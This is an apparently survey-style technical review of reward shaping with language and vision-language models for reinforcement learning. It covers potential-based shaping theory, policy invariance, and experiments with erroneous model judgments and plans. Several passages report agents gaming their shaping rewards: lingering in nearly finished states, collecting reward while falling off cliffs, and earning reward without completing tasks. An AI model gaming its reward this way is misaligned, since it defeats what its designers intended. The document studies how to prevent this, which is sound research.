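Müller and Kudenko also tested RL-VLM-F, an earlier system that uses the learned score itself as a reward at every step. They added the task reward to it for a fair comparison. On the window-opening and microwave-opening tasks, RL-VLM-F worked about as well as potential-based shaping. But on the button, burner and light-switch tasks, it interfered with learning a good policy, because the agent could keep collecting reward in states that the model had wrongly rated highly.

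The comparison with unshaped agents is less certain because they stored up to a million past steps, while the agents with VLM-PBRS stored only 200,000. A smaller store discards old experience sooner, which could speed up or slow down learning. RL-VLM-F also used the smaller store, so this difference doesn't affect its comparison with VLM-PBRS.

### Learning from wrong judgments

The vision-language models made many mistakes. Müller and Kudenko took 100 images from successful attempts at each task and had the model compare every image with every other, in both orders:

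| Task | Correct choices | Second image chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Button | 59.4% | 81% |
| Window | 54.7% | 94% |
| Drawer | 47.7% | 93% |
| Door | 48.5% | 89% |
| Microwave | 75.3% | 40% |
| Burner | 70.2% | 41% |
| Light switch | 60.4% | 56% |

Always choosing the second image would be right 49.5% of the time, so the choices for the drawer and the door were no better than chance. These are the two tasks where shaping helped only slightly.

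A model that chose the second window image 94% of the time could still help because the system picks the order of each pair at random. Suppose the model always chooses the second image unless the first is clearly better. The better image then wins every time it is second and occasionally when it is first, so over many pairs it wins slightly more than half of its comparisons, and the potential still rises towards the goal. The preference for second images mostly cancels out, but it weakens the signal.

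To test the effect of wrong judgments, Müller and Kudenko replaced the vision-language model with a program that gave wrong answers at a chosen rate and correct ones otherwise. They ran 20 agents at each level of accuracy on the door task. More accurate answers generally led to faster learning. When most of the answers were wrong, agents at first learned more slowly than those without shaping, because the potential led them away from the goal. They eventually learned the task even when every answer was wrong.

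All the shaped agents eventually did better than the unshaped ones, including those shaped with entirely wrong answers. Müller and Kudenko suggest that even a wrong potential may make the agent explore more efficiently. The difference in stored experience is another possible cause. Either way, some of the improvement may not come from the vision-language model's knowledge. The advantage of accurate answers over random ones is better evidence that this knowledge helps.

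### Progress functions and milestones

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, used GPT-4o to write a potential function as code. GPT-4o receives a description of the robot's surroundings and the available measurements, such as object positions. In a single reply, it writes a list of subtasks, a function that identifies the current subtask and the potential function Φ, which measures overall progress. The shaping reward is the discounted change in Φ. The policy also receives an embedding of the current subtask's name, such as "Grasp object".

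On two difficult robot tasks, this agent succeeded almost every time, while the comparison methods stayed below 15%. Rewarding the agent with Φ itself at every step worked much worse. Its total reward kept rising, but its success rate fell after an early increase. This would happen if the agent learned to stay in nearly finished states, since 100 steps at 90% progress would earn 90 points. Zhang and colleagues' method needed only one query, compared with 5,000 for Müller and Kudenko's, but it requires exact measurements of the objects.

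*World Potential Model* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to language-model agents that act through text. For each task, the system turns one successful expert attempt into an ordered list of milestones, numbered from 0 for no progress to 1 for completion. A separate language model, used without further training, identifies which milestone the agent has reached. The system uses changes in the milestone number to credit individual steps, but because of how it adds up these credits, the reward is not policy-invariant in general.

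Seven pretrained models chose the more advanced of two situations 92.5% of the time on average, far more often than Müller and Kudenko's models did with images. However, this test was easier because the text they were given includes what the agent has done, and because the researchers left out pairs with nearly equal progress for one of the two environments. The models were less accurate at placing a situation on the list of milestones, averaging 74.7%.

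Zhao and colleagues compared their agents with agents trained by GRPO, an algorithm that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task. When the only reward is for the final result, GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same credit. The milestones raised success by a modest 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points in all six combinations of agent and environment, with agents that could already complete many of the tasks.

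### Fading the reward out

A shaping reward that helps a beginner may hold back a skilled agent, as the paddle bonus did in Kaplan's Breakout experiment. One remedy is to reduce the reward as the agent improves, for example by training on

R + (1 − p)F,

where p is the agent's recent success rate. An agent that never succeeds receives the full shaping reward, and one that succeeds 90% of the time receives a tenth of it. If success falls again, the shaping reward returns.

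Fading out the shaping reward would not have prevented Motif's agents from hallucinating the Oracle, because the environment counted those episodes as successes. Fading can also remove a reward that is still useful. When Klissarov and colleagues gave the game's score more weight relative to the shaping reward F, performance declined until it matched that of agents trained on the score alone. They kept the weights fixed during each run, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from reducing F gradually.

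### Queries, human work and gains

None of these systems needs people to label examples, but each needs something else from them:

| System | Queries to the model | Other requirements | Gain over the same algorithm without shaping | Compared with novelty bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klissarov and colleagues | Up to 500,000 before training | Game messages and recorded play | From 0 to about 30% on the Oracle task, mostly through hallucination | Better on most tasks |
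| Wang and colleagues | 1 to 4 per reward function, not counting retries | A description of the task and its data | From 2.3% to 97.6% on DoorKey-8×8 | Far better than RND on this task |
| Müller and Kudenko | About 5,000 per million steps | A short goal and camera images | Faster on all seven tasks | Not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 | Exact measurements of the objects | No unshaped agent for comparison | Not tested |
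| Zhao and colleagues | Grows with the number of steps | One successful attempt per task | 3.1 to 8.3 points | Not tested |

The gains come from different tasks and algorithms, so they can't be used to rank the methods. *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2024) more directly compared several ways of getting rewards from language models. According to Müller and Kudenko's summary, learning a reward from the model's preferences worked best. Rewards written as code matched the tasks better than similarity scores did, but they needed a useful symbolic description of the environment. Asking the model directly for a numerical reward failed in more complex environments.

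Code is the cheapest choice where such a description exists. Wang and colleagues estimate that all the calls in their experiment with three language models cost about $9.49. Where only images are available, comparing pairs of them takes more queries but doesn't require exact measurements.

The evidence that these rewards beat novelty bonuses is much weaker than the evidence that they beat no shaping. Motif provides the best comparison, with three tuned novelty methods on the same game. Wang and colleagues tested only RND, mostly at a single setting, and it failed. AMIGo did well on a large key-and-door task without using language, so exploration methods of this sort may be able to solve such tasks with more training than the 3,000 episodes that Wang and colleagues allowed.

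## Whether the added reward changes the best policy

Müller and Kudenko's agents eventually learned to open the door even when every judgment behind their potential was wrong, while agents that received the learned score directly as reward sometimes settled on poor policies. Policy invariance explains the difference, but the 1999 theorem covers only a fixed potential that depends on the current state, and episodes that either never end or end at a potential of zero. Most of the language systems don't meet these conditions, so each needs a separate argument with its own conditions. LEARN's potential depends on past actions, VLM-PBRS changes its potential during training, and ELLA and EAGER add bonuses instead of changes in potential.

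### Adding the action counts to the state

If one agent walks to a spot in a room and another jumps most of the way there, they arrive with different action-frequency vectors. LEARN gives them different potentials, so its potential is not a function of the game's state.

The solution is to enlarge the state to (s, c), where c is the number of times the agent has taken each action. The next s still depends on the current s and the action, and one of the counts goes up by one, so the enlarged state and the next action determine the next potential. The state needs counts rather than frequencies because the effect of an action on the frequencies depends on how many actions came before it. If half of an agent's actions so far were moves to the left, one more raises that share to 67% after two actions but only to 50.5% after a hundred.

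The theorem then applies to the enlarged problem. The counts affect neither the figure's movements nor the task reward, so a policy that was best in the original game is still best in the enlarged problem. *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a similar proof for potentials that depend on all the states the agent has visited. The potential subtracted when the agent acts depends only on states it has already visited, so it is the same for every action.

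However, an agent whose only input is the screen has no access to its counts. The same screen can have a high potential in one episode and a low one in the next, so the shaped return from that point on also differs. This makes learning noisier without changing which policy is best.

### What remains when an episode ends

Over an episode of N steps, LEARN's shaping rewards add up to

λ[γᴺΦ(f_N) − Φ(f₀)],

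which is the sum that Jenner and colleagues give for any potential, multiplied by the weight λ. The starting potential Φ(f₀) is the same for every attempt at a task with the same instruction, so it makes no difference. The other term vanishes in an endless game, but LEARN's tasks can be very short. Successful runs through task 4 averaged at most about 42 steps, and 0.99⁴² is about 0.66, so roughly two thirds of the last potential would remain in the return.

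This can reverse the order of two policies. Suppose γ is 0.99, λ is 0.2 and the task reward is 1. One route reaches the goal in 100 steps with actions that LEARN considers a complete mismatch, and another takes 120 steps with actions that match perfectly. Leaving out the starting potential, their returns are:

| Route | Task return | Leftover shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps, last potential −1 | 0.370 | −0.073 | 0.297 |
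| 120 steps, last potential 1 | 0.302 | 0.060 | 0.362 |

The slower route now has the higher return. With these numbers, a matching route could be up to 39 steps longer than the mismatched one and still have a higher return.

Grześ showed that the potential has to be zero at the end of the episode. The last shaping reward then subtracts whatever potential the agent had built up, and the faster route is better again. Goyal and colleagues don't state this condition, but their proof covers the 15 tasks only if the program sets the last potential to zero.

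The problem grows with λ. The example command in *rl-learn*, Goyal's published code for LEARN, sets λ to 1, although the experiments used a value chosen separately for each task. With λ at 1 and no correction at the end, an agent that matched the instruction perfectly and died after 10 steps would get a return of about 0.90. An agent that matched it equally well and reached the goal after 100 steps would get about 0.74. Dying early would score higher because the agent would collect the leftover potential sooner.

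Müller and Kudenko set the potential to zero in terminal states. Skipping this step would hardly matter in their Meta-World tasks, because every episode lasts 500 steps whatever the agent does. With γ = 0.99, discounting would by then reduce the final potential to less than 1% of its value.

The condition also has a drawback, which *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes. If the only task reward is for reaching the goal, setting the last potential to zero gives all failed episodes the same return again, however close the agent came. The rewards at individual steps still differ, so an algorithm that learns from single steps can use them, but one that compares only the returns of complete episodes cannot. The paper's method therefore keeps the last potential to learn faster, even though this may change the best policy.

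### Shaping as a better first guess

Potential-based shaping has the same effect as giving the agent different initial estimates. Wiewiora proved this in 2003 for Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a). Each is the return the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. After moving to s' with reward r, the algorithm changes the estimate in proportion to its error,

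r + γ max Q(s', ·) − Q(s, a),

where the maximum is over the actions available in s'. Adding the shaping reward gives

r + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s', ·) − Q(s, a)

= r + γ max[Q(s', ·) + Φ(s')] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)].

The second line is the error of a learner without shaping whose estimates are higher by Φ. If that learner starts with these higher estimates and has the same experiences as the shaped learner, it makes the same corrections. In each state, Φ raises the estimates for all actions equally, so both learners rank the actions in the same order. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) describes the result as equivalent to choosing the initial values thoughtfully.

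A wrong potential is therefore like wrong initial estimates, which the agent can correct with experience. This also explains why an ideal potential failed on Müller and Kudenko's grid when the agent's initial estimates were 1 or −1. Adding the potential to those estimates made them all 1 too high or 1 too low.

Müller and Kudenko use the same equivalence to explain why the potential has to be zero in terminal states. The agent takes no actions in a terminal state, so it never corrects its value estimate there. If the potential of that state is 0.5, the estimate stays 0.5 too high.

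Wiewiora's proof applies to algorithms that store their estimates in a table, where correcting one estimate doesn't affect the others. In a neural network, correcting one estimate usually changes many others, and PPO adjusts its policy directly instead of reading the best action from a table. With PPO, shaping still leaves the set of best policies unchanged, but it is no longer exactly equivalent to changing the initial estimates.

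### Potentials that change during training

The theorem relies on the added rewards cancelling out, which requires the agent to lose as much potential on leaving a state as it gained on entering. If the potential changes in between, the two amounts no longer cancel. Suppose an agent enters a state with a potential of 0.3, and an update then raises that potential to 0.7. The agent loses 0.7 on leaving, and the extra loss of 0.4 has nothing to do with the task.

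With novelty as the potential, the agent would regularly gain reward just for visiting a state, because the visit makes the state more familiar. If a state's novelty were 0.6 when the agent arrived and 0.5 when it left, the agent would gain about 0.1.

Devlin and Kudenko solved this in 2012 by making the potential depend on time as well as on the state:

F = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t),

where t and t' are the times at which the agent entered s and s'. In the first example, the agent loses 0.3 on leaving, as it would have without the update. The sum cancels again, and the potential can change at every step without changing the best policy. The last potential still has to be zero. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* uses this approach to turn novelty bonuses into potentials, and sets the potential to zero at the last step of each episode.

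Müller and Kudenko cite the 2012 result for VLM-PBRS. The system recalculates the stored shaping rewards after each update to the potential, so the agent never learns from a mixture of old and new potentials. But the agent's estimates still reflect the old potential and it has to adjust them each time, so frequent updates can slow learning even though they leave the best policy unchanged. Bahrpeyma considers it an open question how fast a shaping reward can change before learning becomes unstable.

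### Advice about actions

An instruction such as "jump over the skull" recommends an action, not a state. A potential can include this information by depending on both the state and the action, as Φ(s, a). *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) explains why such a potential requires a correction. The shaped value of an action is its true value minus Φ(s, a). Because Φ(s, a) can differ between actions, subtracting it can change which action has the highest value.

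Suppose going left has a true value of 0.8 and going right 0.7, and the advice gives left a potential of 0.5 and right 0.1. After shaping, left has a value of 0.3 and right 0.6. The agent would go right, although left has both the higher true value and the higher potential. It has to add the potential back before comparing the actions to choose correctly.

Most advice comes as a bonus rather than a potential. Dynamic potential-based advice was designed to convert any such bonus into a potential learned during training. Behboudian and colleagues showed, in theory and in experiments, that the method is flawed and can change the best policy.

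Policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES) gradually reduces the weight of the advice to zero. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that this guarantees policy invariance by the end of training. Bad advice can still waste much of the training time, and the agent may need further practice to unlearn it.

The fading rule R + (1 − p)F, where p is the agent's success rate, does not guarantee that the best policy stays the same. The weight on the shaping reward F reaches zero only if the agent always succeeds. If a misleading F keeps the success rate at 60%, 40% of F remains for as long as the agent trains.

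### ELLA's repayment and the size of its bonuses

ELLA's bonuses are not changes in a potential function, and Ng, Harada and Russell proved that rewards like these can change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the environment. Mirchandani and colleagues rely on knowing that the task reward comes only with success, that each episode has a time limit, and that the number of subtasks is fixed.

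When the agent succeeds, ELLA subtracts the bonuses it gave, scaled up to offset discounting. A bonus of λ at step t adds γᵗλ to the return. If the agent reaches the goal at step N, ELLA subtracts γᵗ⁻ᴺλ from the last reward, which lowers the return by the same γᵗλ after discounting. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.25 at step 20 reduces the last reward by about 0.37 if the agent succeeds at step 60.

A successful episode therefore has the same return with and without the bonuses, and the agent gains nothing by visiting extra objects on the way to the goal. Failed episodes keep their bonuses. Mirchandani and colleagues note that removing these too would preserve the best policy, but every failure would then have a return of zero and the agent would lose much of the guidance.

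The remaining risk is that the agent prefers collecting bonuses to reaching the goal. To rule this out, the bonuses in a failed episode have to be worth less than a success. An agent can earn at most one bonus for each subtask in the set G_l, so its bonuses are worth at most λ|G_l|. The least valuable success comes at the last allowed step H and is worth γᴴr_H, where r_H is the task reward at that step. It is therefore enough that

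λ < γᴴr_H / |G_l|.

In the one-room PutNext task, H is 128, r_H is 2 and there are 36 subtasks. With γ = 0.99, the limit is about 0.015. Mirchandani and colleagues also considered less cautious limits, which assume that the best policy always succeeds within a certain number of steps. Putting their assumptions into the formula gives values close to the ones they tested:

| The best policy always succeeds within | Limit from the formula | λ tested |
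|---|---|---|
| 128 steps | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 100 steps | 0.060 | 0.05 |
| 40 steps | 0.267 | 0.25 |

The smallest bonus had little effect on how fast the agent learned, while the middle values sped up learning. Mirchandani and colleagues also tested much larger bonuses, deliberately set above the limit, which distracted the agent from the goal and made learning unstable. For the main PutNext experiments, they used a bonus of 0.25, about 16 times the most conservative limit.

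That limit is stricter than necessary because it assumes that the agent could complete all 36 subtasks in one episode, but a room contains only some of the objects. If only eight subtasks were possible, the limit would be 0.069 even without any assumption about the best policy. The 40-step assumption is reasonable for this task, which BabyAI's hand-written program completes in about 12 steps on average.

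### When success is uncertain

The argument for ELLA compares a failure with a success, so it assumes that the best policy always succeeds. Suppose an agent has time either to cross the room and try a lever that opens the goal one time in ten, or to visit two objects that earn a bonus of 0.25 each. A success is worth 2, and discounting is negligible. The bonuses total 0.5, well below the value of a success, so they satisfy the limit. But the lever has an expected return of only 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so the agent would get a higher return by visiting the objects, even though they earn no task reward.

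Bonuses can change which policy is best even when one policy always succeeds, if another is risky. Suppose a safe route always gives a return of 9.1, while a risky one gives 18 half the time and 0 otherwise. On the task reward alone, the safe route is slightly better, with an average return of 9.1 against 9. If the agent collects bonuses worth 0.5 in each failed attempt, the risky route's average rises to 9.25, making it the better choice. When outcomes are random, the bonuses have to be small compared with the differences in average return between policies, which a designer rarely knows in advance.

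Moves in BabyAI have predictable results, so neither example describes it exactly. But the agent sees only part of the room and doesn't know where the objects are, so even with the best policy it may search in the wrong place first. It usually has plenty of time to recover in a single room, but it is less certain to succeed within the time limit in a maze or with a long sequence of instructions.

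### EAGER's larger bonuses

Carta and colleagues use the same repayment for EAGER, and the same limit with the number of questions k in place of the number of subtasks:

λ < γᴴr_H / k.

A "put next to" goal has only four questions, so the reward for each answer can be larger than the reward for one of ELLA's subtasks. With a time limit of 128 steps, as in ELLA's test, the most cautious value for the reward per answer is about 0.14. Carta and colleagues used 2.4, which is almost exactly what the formula gives if the best policy always succeeds within 40 steps.

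This protects the best policy, but an agent that is still learning and needs much longer to succeed may get a higher return by failing. In the earlier example, an agent received 4.08 for picking up the red ball. If it picks up the ball at step 20 and then wanders until time runs out, its return is about 3.3. If it carries the ball to the blue box and succeeds at step 100, all its bonuses are subtracted and its return is about 2.2. Success gives the higher return once the agent can reach it faster. EAGER's agents learned this task well, so the incentive to fail did not prevent them from finding quick solutions.

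Carta and colleagues also trained an agent without the repayment in one-room PutNext. It learned faster at first, because successful episodes earned bonuses too, but then got stuck with a worse policy. This is direct evidence, though from only one task, that keeping the best policy unchanged can matter in practice.

The limit on λ does not apply when EAGER is combined with RIDE, because the limit assumes a task reward that comes only with success, and RIDE adds rewards throughout the episode. Carta and colleagues therefore could not calculate a safe weight for the combination, and took the value that Mirchandani and colleagues had used to combine ELLA with RIDE.

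### Bonuses without a guarantee

Kaplan's and Waytowich's agents keep the bonuses for completed commands even when they succeed at the task. The command list prevents them from earning the same bonus repeatedly, but the bonuses can still make a slower route more attractive. An agent that skips one command by taking a shortcut loses the bonuses for that command and all the later ones.

Reward functions written by language models have the same weakness. Wang and colleagues do not require the generated code to take the form of a potential, so they do not claim policy invariance. They note that even a one-time bonus can change which trajectory the agent prefers. With MiniGrid's reward of 1 − 0.9·n/n_max and a limit of 100 steps, a 10-step detour lowers the reward by 0.09. A one-time bonus of 0.2 for an unnecessary key would make that detour worthwhile, if discounting is negligible.

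Rewards given at every step are more dangerous because the agent stops receiving them when it finishes the task. One of the generated functions for DoorKey gave a reward of 0.01 for each step the agent held the key. With the same limit of 100 steps, each step of waiting reduces the reward for finishing by only 0.009, so without discounting the agent would gain by standing still with the key and finishing just before time ran out. A longer time limit makes the reduction per step smaller.

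Novelty bonuses such as L-NovelD's also don't guarantee that the best policy stays the same, but they tend to shrink as the agent becomes familiar with its environment. If they disappear, the agent finishes its training on the task reward alone, as with PIES. Motif's reward does not fade this way, because it counts messages separately in each episode.

| Shaping reward | Conditions for leaving the best policy unchanged |
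|---|---|
| LEARN and PixL2R | The potential is zero at the end of the episode |
| VLM-PBRS | The same condition, which its design meets, and consistent use of the changing potential |
| ELLA and EAGER | The agent can be sure of success, outcomes are not random, and λ is below the limit |
| L-NovelD | No general guarantee, unless the bonus fades to zero |
| Lists of commands, Motif and unrestricted generated code | No general guarantee |

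The progress function that GPT-4o wrote for Zhang, Gao and colleagues is an exception among the generated rewards because their agent receives the discounted change in the function, so the conditions for potential-based shaping apply. A reward written by a language model is therefore guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged if the system uses the model's code as a potential and handles the end of the episode correctly.

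### The policy an agent actually reaches

Policy invariance means that the added reward leaves the best policy unchanged, but an agent may still never find that policy. Training on the sparse task reward alone also leaves the best policy unchanged, since nothing is added, yet many of Müller and Kudenko's unshaped agents never reached the goal and had a return of zero throughout training. The runs that reached it by chance soon learned the best policy.

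An agent can also stop improving under a reward that satisfies the theorem. Carta and colleagues say that on EAGER's Unlock task, the agents with ELLA, with RIDE and without shaping all got stuck in a local optimum, a policy that small changes don't improve. The agent without shaping trained on the original task reward, so a change in the best policy can't explain why it got stuck.

A reward that isn't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged can still lead to a much better policy within the available training time, as the generated code did on the larger DoorKey task. The agents there learned to finish the task, but the result doesn't show whether they took the fastest route.

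Success rates can hide this difference, because the 100-step and 120-step routes in LEARN's example both count as successes. Müller and Kudenko therefore measured the discounted task return. Their agents received a reward of 1 for every step after the object reached its goal position, so an agent that opened the window sooner and kept it open scored higher than one that barely succeeded.

Details of the training program can also undo a guarantee. Bahrpeyma lists stored experience and reward normalisation among the features of modern systems that affect whether it holds. Many programs normalise rewards by dividing them by a running measure of their spread. If this divisor rises from 1 to 2 while the agent is in a state with a potential of 0.5, the agent gains about 0.5 for entering and loses only 0.25 for leaving. A fixed divisor would scale both amounts equally, so they would still cancel.

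## When the words and the task come apart

Policy invariance concerns the best policy in the long run. When training is limited, it also matters how often the shaping reward is wrong and what the mistakes lead the agent to do. The instruction itself may be wrong or incomplete, like the description in LEARN's task 6 that left out the ladder. The model may also misinterpret a good instruction, for example by linking "jump" to the wrong buttons. Even a model that links the words to the right actions may give false positive rewards for behaviour that only resembles the instruction, such as pressing left against a wall.

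Each fault needs a different remedy, since even a perfectly accurate model can't help an agent that has the wrong instruction. The faults are hard to tell apart in ordinary experiments because they can all lower the same score, so researchers have tested some of them separately by adding mistakes on purpose.

### Plans with deliberate mistakes

The clearest tests of wrong instructions use symbolic plans instead of sentences. A plan is an ordered list of conditions, such as "the robot is in room D and has flag D", and a program checks exactly which ones hold. This rules out misreading, so any harm comes from the plan or from how the system turns it into a reward. The potential rises as the agent completes steps and is zero at the end of the episode, so even a bad plan leaves the best policy unchanged.

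In *Overcoming incorrect knowledge in plan-based reward shaping*, Efthymiadis, Devlin and Kudenko (2016) used a maze where an agent collects flags and receives 100 points for each one when it reaches the exit. They gave some agents plans that included one, two or three nonexistent flags. These agents did worse than an agent with a correct plan throughout the 50,000 episodes, and their behaviour hardly changed after the first 5,000. The best policy was unchanged, but the agents didn't find it.

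The system fixed this by correcting the plan during training. If the agent rarely found a flag, it searched the room where the flag was supposed to be. If the search failed, the system deleted the flag and made a new plan. Within a few hundred episodes, the agent did as well as one with a correct plan. However, the search relied on resetting the simulation to earlier states, which isn't possible with a real robot.

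Müller, Berg and Kudenko (2023), in *Using Incomplete and Incorrect Plans to Shape Reinforcement Learning*, tried a wider range of mistakes. They compared a linear potential, which rises by the same amount with each step of the plan, with an exponential one, which becomes 32 times larger with each step. Every method had ten runs of 500,000 steps:

| Task | Mistake in the plan | No plan | Linear potential | Exponential potential |
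|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario | Leaves out a hidden key and sends the agent down a ladder that breaks after one use | Succeeds | Slightly better | Slightly better |
| Household | Doesn't specify which key opens which door | Reliable in 40% of runs | Reliable | Reliable, and sooner |
| Household, longer plan | Also adds ten useless steps | As above | Never succeeds | Best of all methods |
| Minecraft-like world | Has the agent collect four pieces of wood first, though it can carry only one | Never succeeds | One unreliable success | All ten runs succeed |

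The agent can therefore learn from a plan that is impossible to follow, as long as parts of it are useful. In the Minecraft-like world, it skipped the steps it couldn't do in the given order and used the later ones.

The linear potential failed on the longer household plan because of discounting. While the agent looks for the next step, it loses (1 − γ)Φ on every move, which grows with the potential. With γ = 0.99, these losses cancel the gain from completing the second step of a plan after about 68 moves, and the gain from the eleventh after only about 8. With the exponential potential, the gain lasts for about 344 moves at any point in the plan. The ten useless steps therefore did harm mainly by making the plan longer.

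The maze agents probably did worse because of how their plans were written. In a published example, every condition after the missing flag includes having that flag, so this one mistake prevents the agent from completing any later step. A list of commands has the same weakness if the agent must complete each command before moving on to the next.

### Scores for reversed and negated instructions

Plans with exact checks don't show what happens when a neural network judges the behaviour. Huang, Liu and colleagues studied this in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, which appeared in 2024 and was revised in 2025. They focused on *cosine similarity*, a common way to compare a trajectory τ with an instruction l. The model turns each into an embedding, and the score is

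E(τ) · E(l) / (‖E(τ)‖ ‖E(l)‖),

where the denominator is the product of the two embeddings' lengths. The score is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

A high score doesn't guarantee that the agent did what the sentence describes. "Take the red pill" and "take the blue pill" share most of their words, so their embeddings may be very similar although the outcomes differ. The score can also be high for an unfinished task. If the instruction is "pick up a tool, then fix a machine", the agent may earn most of the reward just by picking up the tool.

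To test for these errors, the researchers started with trajectories and instructions that matched and then changed one of the two:

- They reversed the order of the frames, so that the agent seemed to undo its actions.
- They negated the instruction, for example by adding "do not".
- They joined two matching pairs and swapped the order of the two parts in either the trajectory or the instruction.
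- They joined two matching pairs and removed half of either the trajectory or the instruction.

The models still gave the altered pairs high scores in all three test environments, even though the researchers had used similar pairs as examples of mismatches in training.

Reversed and unfinished trajectories are more worrying than the other tests, because an agent that is still learning often goes the wrong way or stops halfway. If the agent does two things and the instruction mentions only the first, it has arguably followed the instruction, so a high score isn't clearly wrong. Language models were known to handle negation poorly at the time, but instructions for these games rarely contain it.

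### Rewards for falling off cliffs

Huang, Liu and colleagues next trained agents in three environments with these scores as rewards. They wrote 97 instructions for Montezuma's Revenge. In Minigrid, the agent had to visit at least three objects in the right order across nine rooms. In Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, the agent had a list of instructions that led to mining a diamond.

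One reward model was a simplified PixL2R, which compared the latest frame with the current instruction. The other was ELLM-, based on a system by Du and colleagues, which compared the instruction with changes over several frames. Both used CLIP, further trained on examples from each environment. The researchers used PPO to train agents with these reward models and compared them with agents trained by PPO alone or PPO with DEIR, a novelty bonus.

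In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents received rewards over large areas of the screen, and even for falling off cliffs. In Minigrid, many rewards came before the agent reached the goal, and the model also missed many successes. The researchers attribute these errors to Minigrid's simple coloured shapes, which look very different from CLIP's original training images.

The reward rule made false positives more harmful. An agent could keep earning rewards for the same instruction until they totaled 2, and then the system moved on to the next instruction. If an irrelevant view scored 0.5, the agent could collect the full reward in four steps for an instruction it had not begun to follow.

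The results measure how reliably the agents completed the instructions:

| Added to PPO | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| PixL2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| PixL2R and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| ELLM- and DEIR | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

The score is

exp(average of ln(1 + sₖ)) − 1,

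where sₖ is the success rate on instruction k. The Minigrid and Crafter scores are possible only if sₖ is a percentage. If that is also true for Montezuma's Revenge, an agent that always completed three of the 97 instructions and never any of the others would score about 0.15. So would one that completed 20 of them 1% of the time. All the agents were therefore still near the beginning of the game. They trained on it for 8 million frames, while the researchers cite an estimate that mastering it takes about a billion.

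Minigrid provides the strongest evidence that the rewards were harmful. Adding PixL2R halved plain PPO's score and reduced DEIR's from 55.5 to 17.3. In Montezuma's Revenge, the differences between PPO and the language-based rewards were small. The Crafter results partly reflect a fault in the instructions, because a fixed list doesn't cover what to do when zombies attack. The researchers acknowledge that the list held the agents back.

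In Crafter, about 98% of the PixL2R model's positive judgments were correct on test examples, but an agent trained with its rewards still did much worse than plain PPO. The test examples came from expert play, and an agent early in training gets into many situations that an expert avoids. The agent also repeats whatever earns a reward, so a mistake the model rarely makes on test data can become common during training.

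These results don't show that the original PixL2R would have failed in the same way. Goyal and colleagues used its score as a potential, so an agent gained nothing by staying in a state with a high score. Huang, Liu and colleagues added the similarity score itself to the reward.

Newer models make similar mistakes. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent trained only on a vision-language model's judgments of a nut-assembly task earned more and more reward without ever completing the task. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model designed for robotics, scored some attempts too high and others too low. For example, it gave 2 points out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed.

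### False rewards and missed rewards

A reward model can also fail to reward an agent that has followed the instruction. To compare these missed rewards with false positives, Huang, Liu and colleagues built two artificial reward models from exact information about the game. One rewarded the agent for reaching each subgoal but left out a certain percentage of the rewarded states. The other rewarded every subgoal and also gave a one-time reward of 0.1 at each of a set of other locations covering the same percentage of the map. The false positives lowered the final score more than the missed rewards did.

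However, the same percentage can produce very different numbers of mistakes. On a map with 1,000 locations and 10 subgoals, 20% would mean two missed rewards but 200 false ones, worth 20 in total. The experiment shows that many small false rewards can be worse than a few missed ones, but not that one false reward is worse than one missed reward.

A second experiment used three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent had to leave through a certain door. The reward model again had exact information, and in two versions the researchers deliberately made it too generous. The area under the learning curve is larger when an agent learns sooner:

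| Added to PPO | Area under the curve | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All runs failed | 0% |
| RND (a novelty bonus) | 0.550 | 100% |
| Correct instruction rewards | 0.287 | 100% |
| RND and correct instruction rewards | 0.608 | 100% |
| RND and small rewards for coming near a target | 0.183 | 73.3% |
| RND and rewards for instructions in any order | 0.051 | 16.7% |

Rewards for coming near a target led the agent to visit dead ends more often. It could earn a reward while falling off a cliff if it passed close enough to the target. When the order of the instructions didn't matter, the agent kept trying to follow the last one, "walk left to the door", although the door was locked and it didn't have the key. It would have earned more by completing all the instructions, but it stayed stuck in a local optimum despite the novelty bonus.

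In 2023, Huang and colleagues described the same kind of fault as loosening the constraints of a task. Walking left is a necessary part of the route, and it's wrong only because the agent hasn't done the earlier steps.

The researchers point out that RND alone is equivalent to missing every instruction reward, and that RND alone did much better than RND with false rewards. This comparison is fair for an agent with a good exploration method, but missed rewards do little harm only if the agent has another way to find the goal. Without RND, the agent always failed when it missed every reward, while correct rewards led to success in every run.

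Even when the rewards were correct, PPO learned more slowly with them than with RND. The RND agent learned to jump straight to a rope, while the instructions led the other agent along a longer route, by a ladder and a conveyor belt. The person who wrote the instructions didn't know the shortest route, so the delay wasn't due to a mistake by the model.

### The theoretical argument

Huang, Liu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why false rewards should do more harm. They treat the language reward as an estimate h(s) of V\*(s), the best return available from state s. If the only task reward is 1 at the goal, a state d steps away has a value of about γᵈ. An agent rewarded for an instruction it hasn't followed will have to go back, so it is further from the goal than its reward indicates. With γ = 0.99, a state that seems 50 steps away has an estimated value of 0.61, but if the real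 distance is 100 steps, its true value is 0.37.

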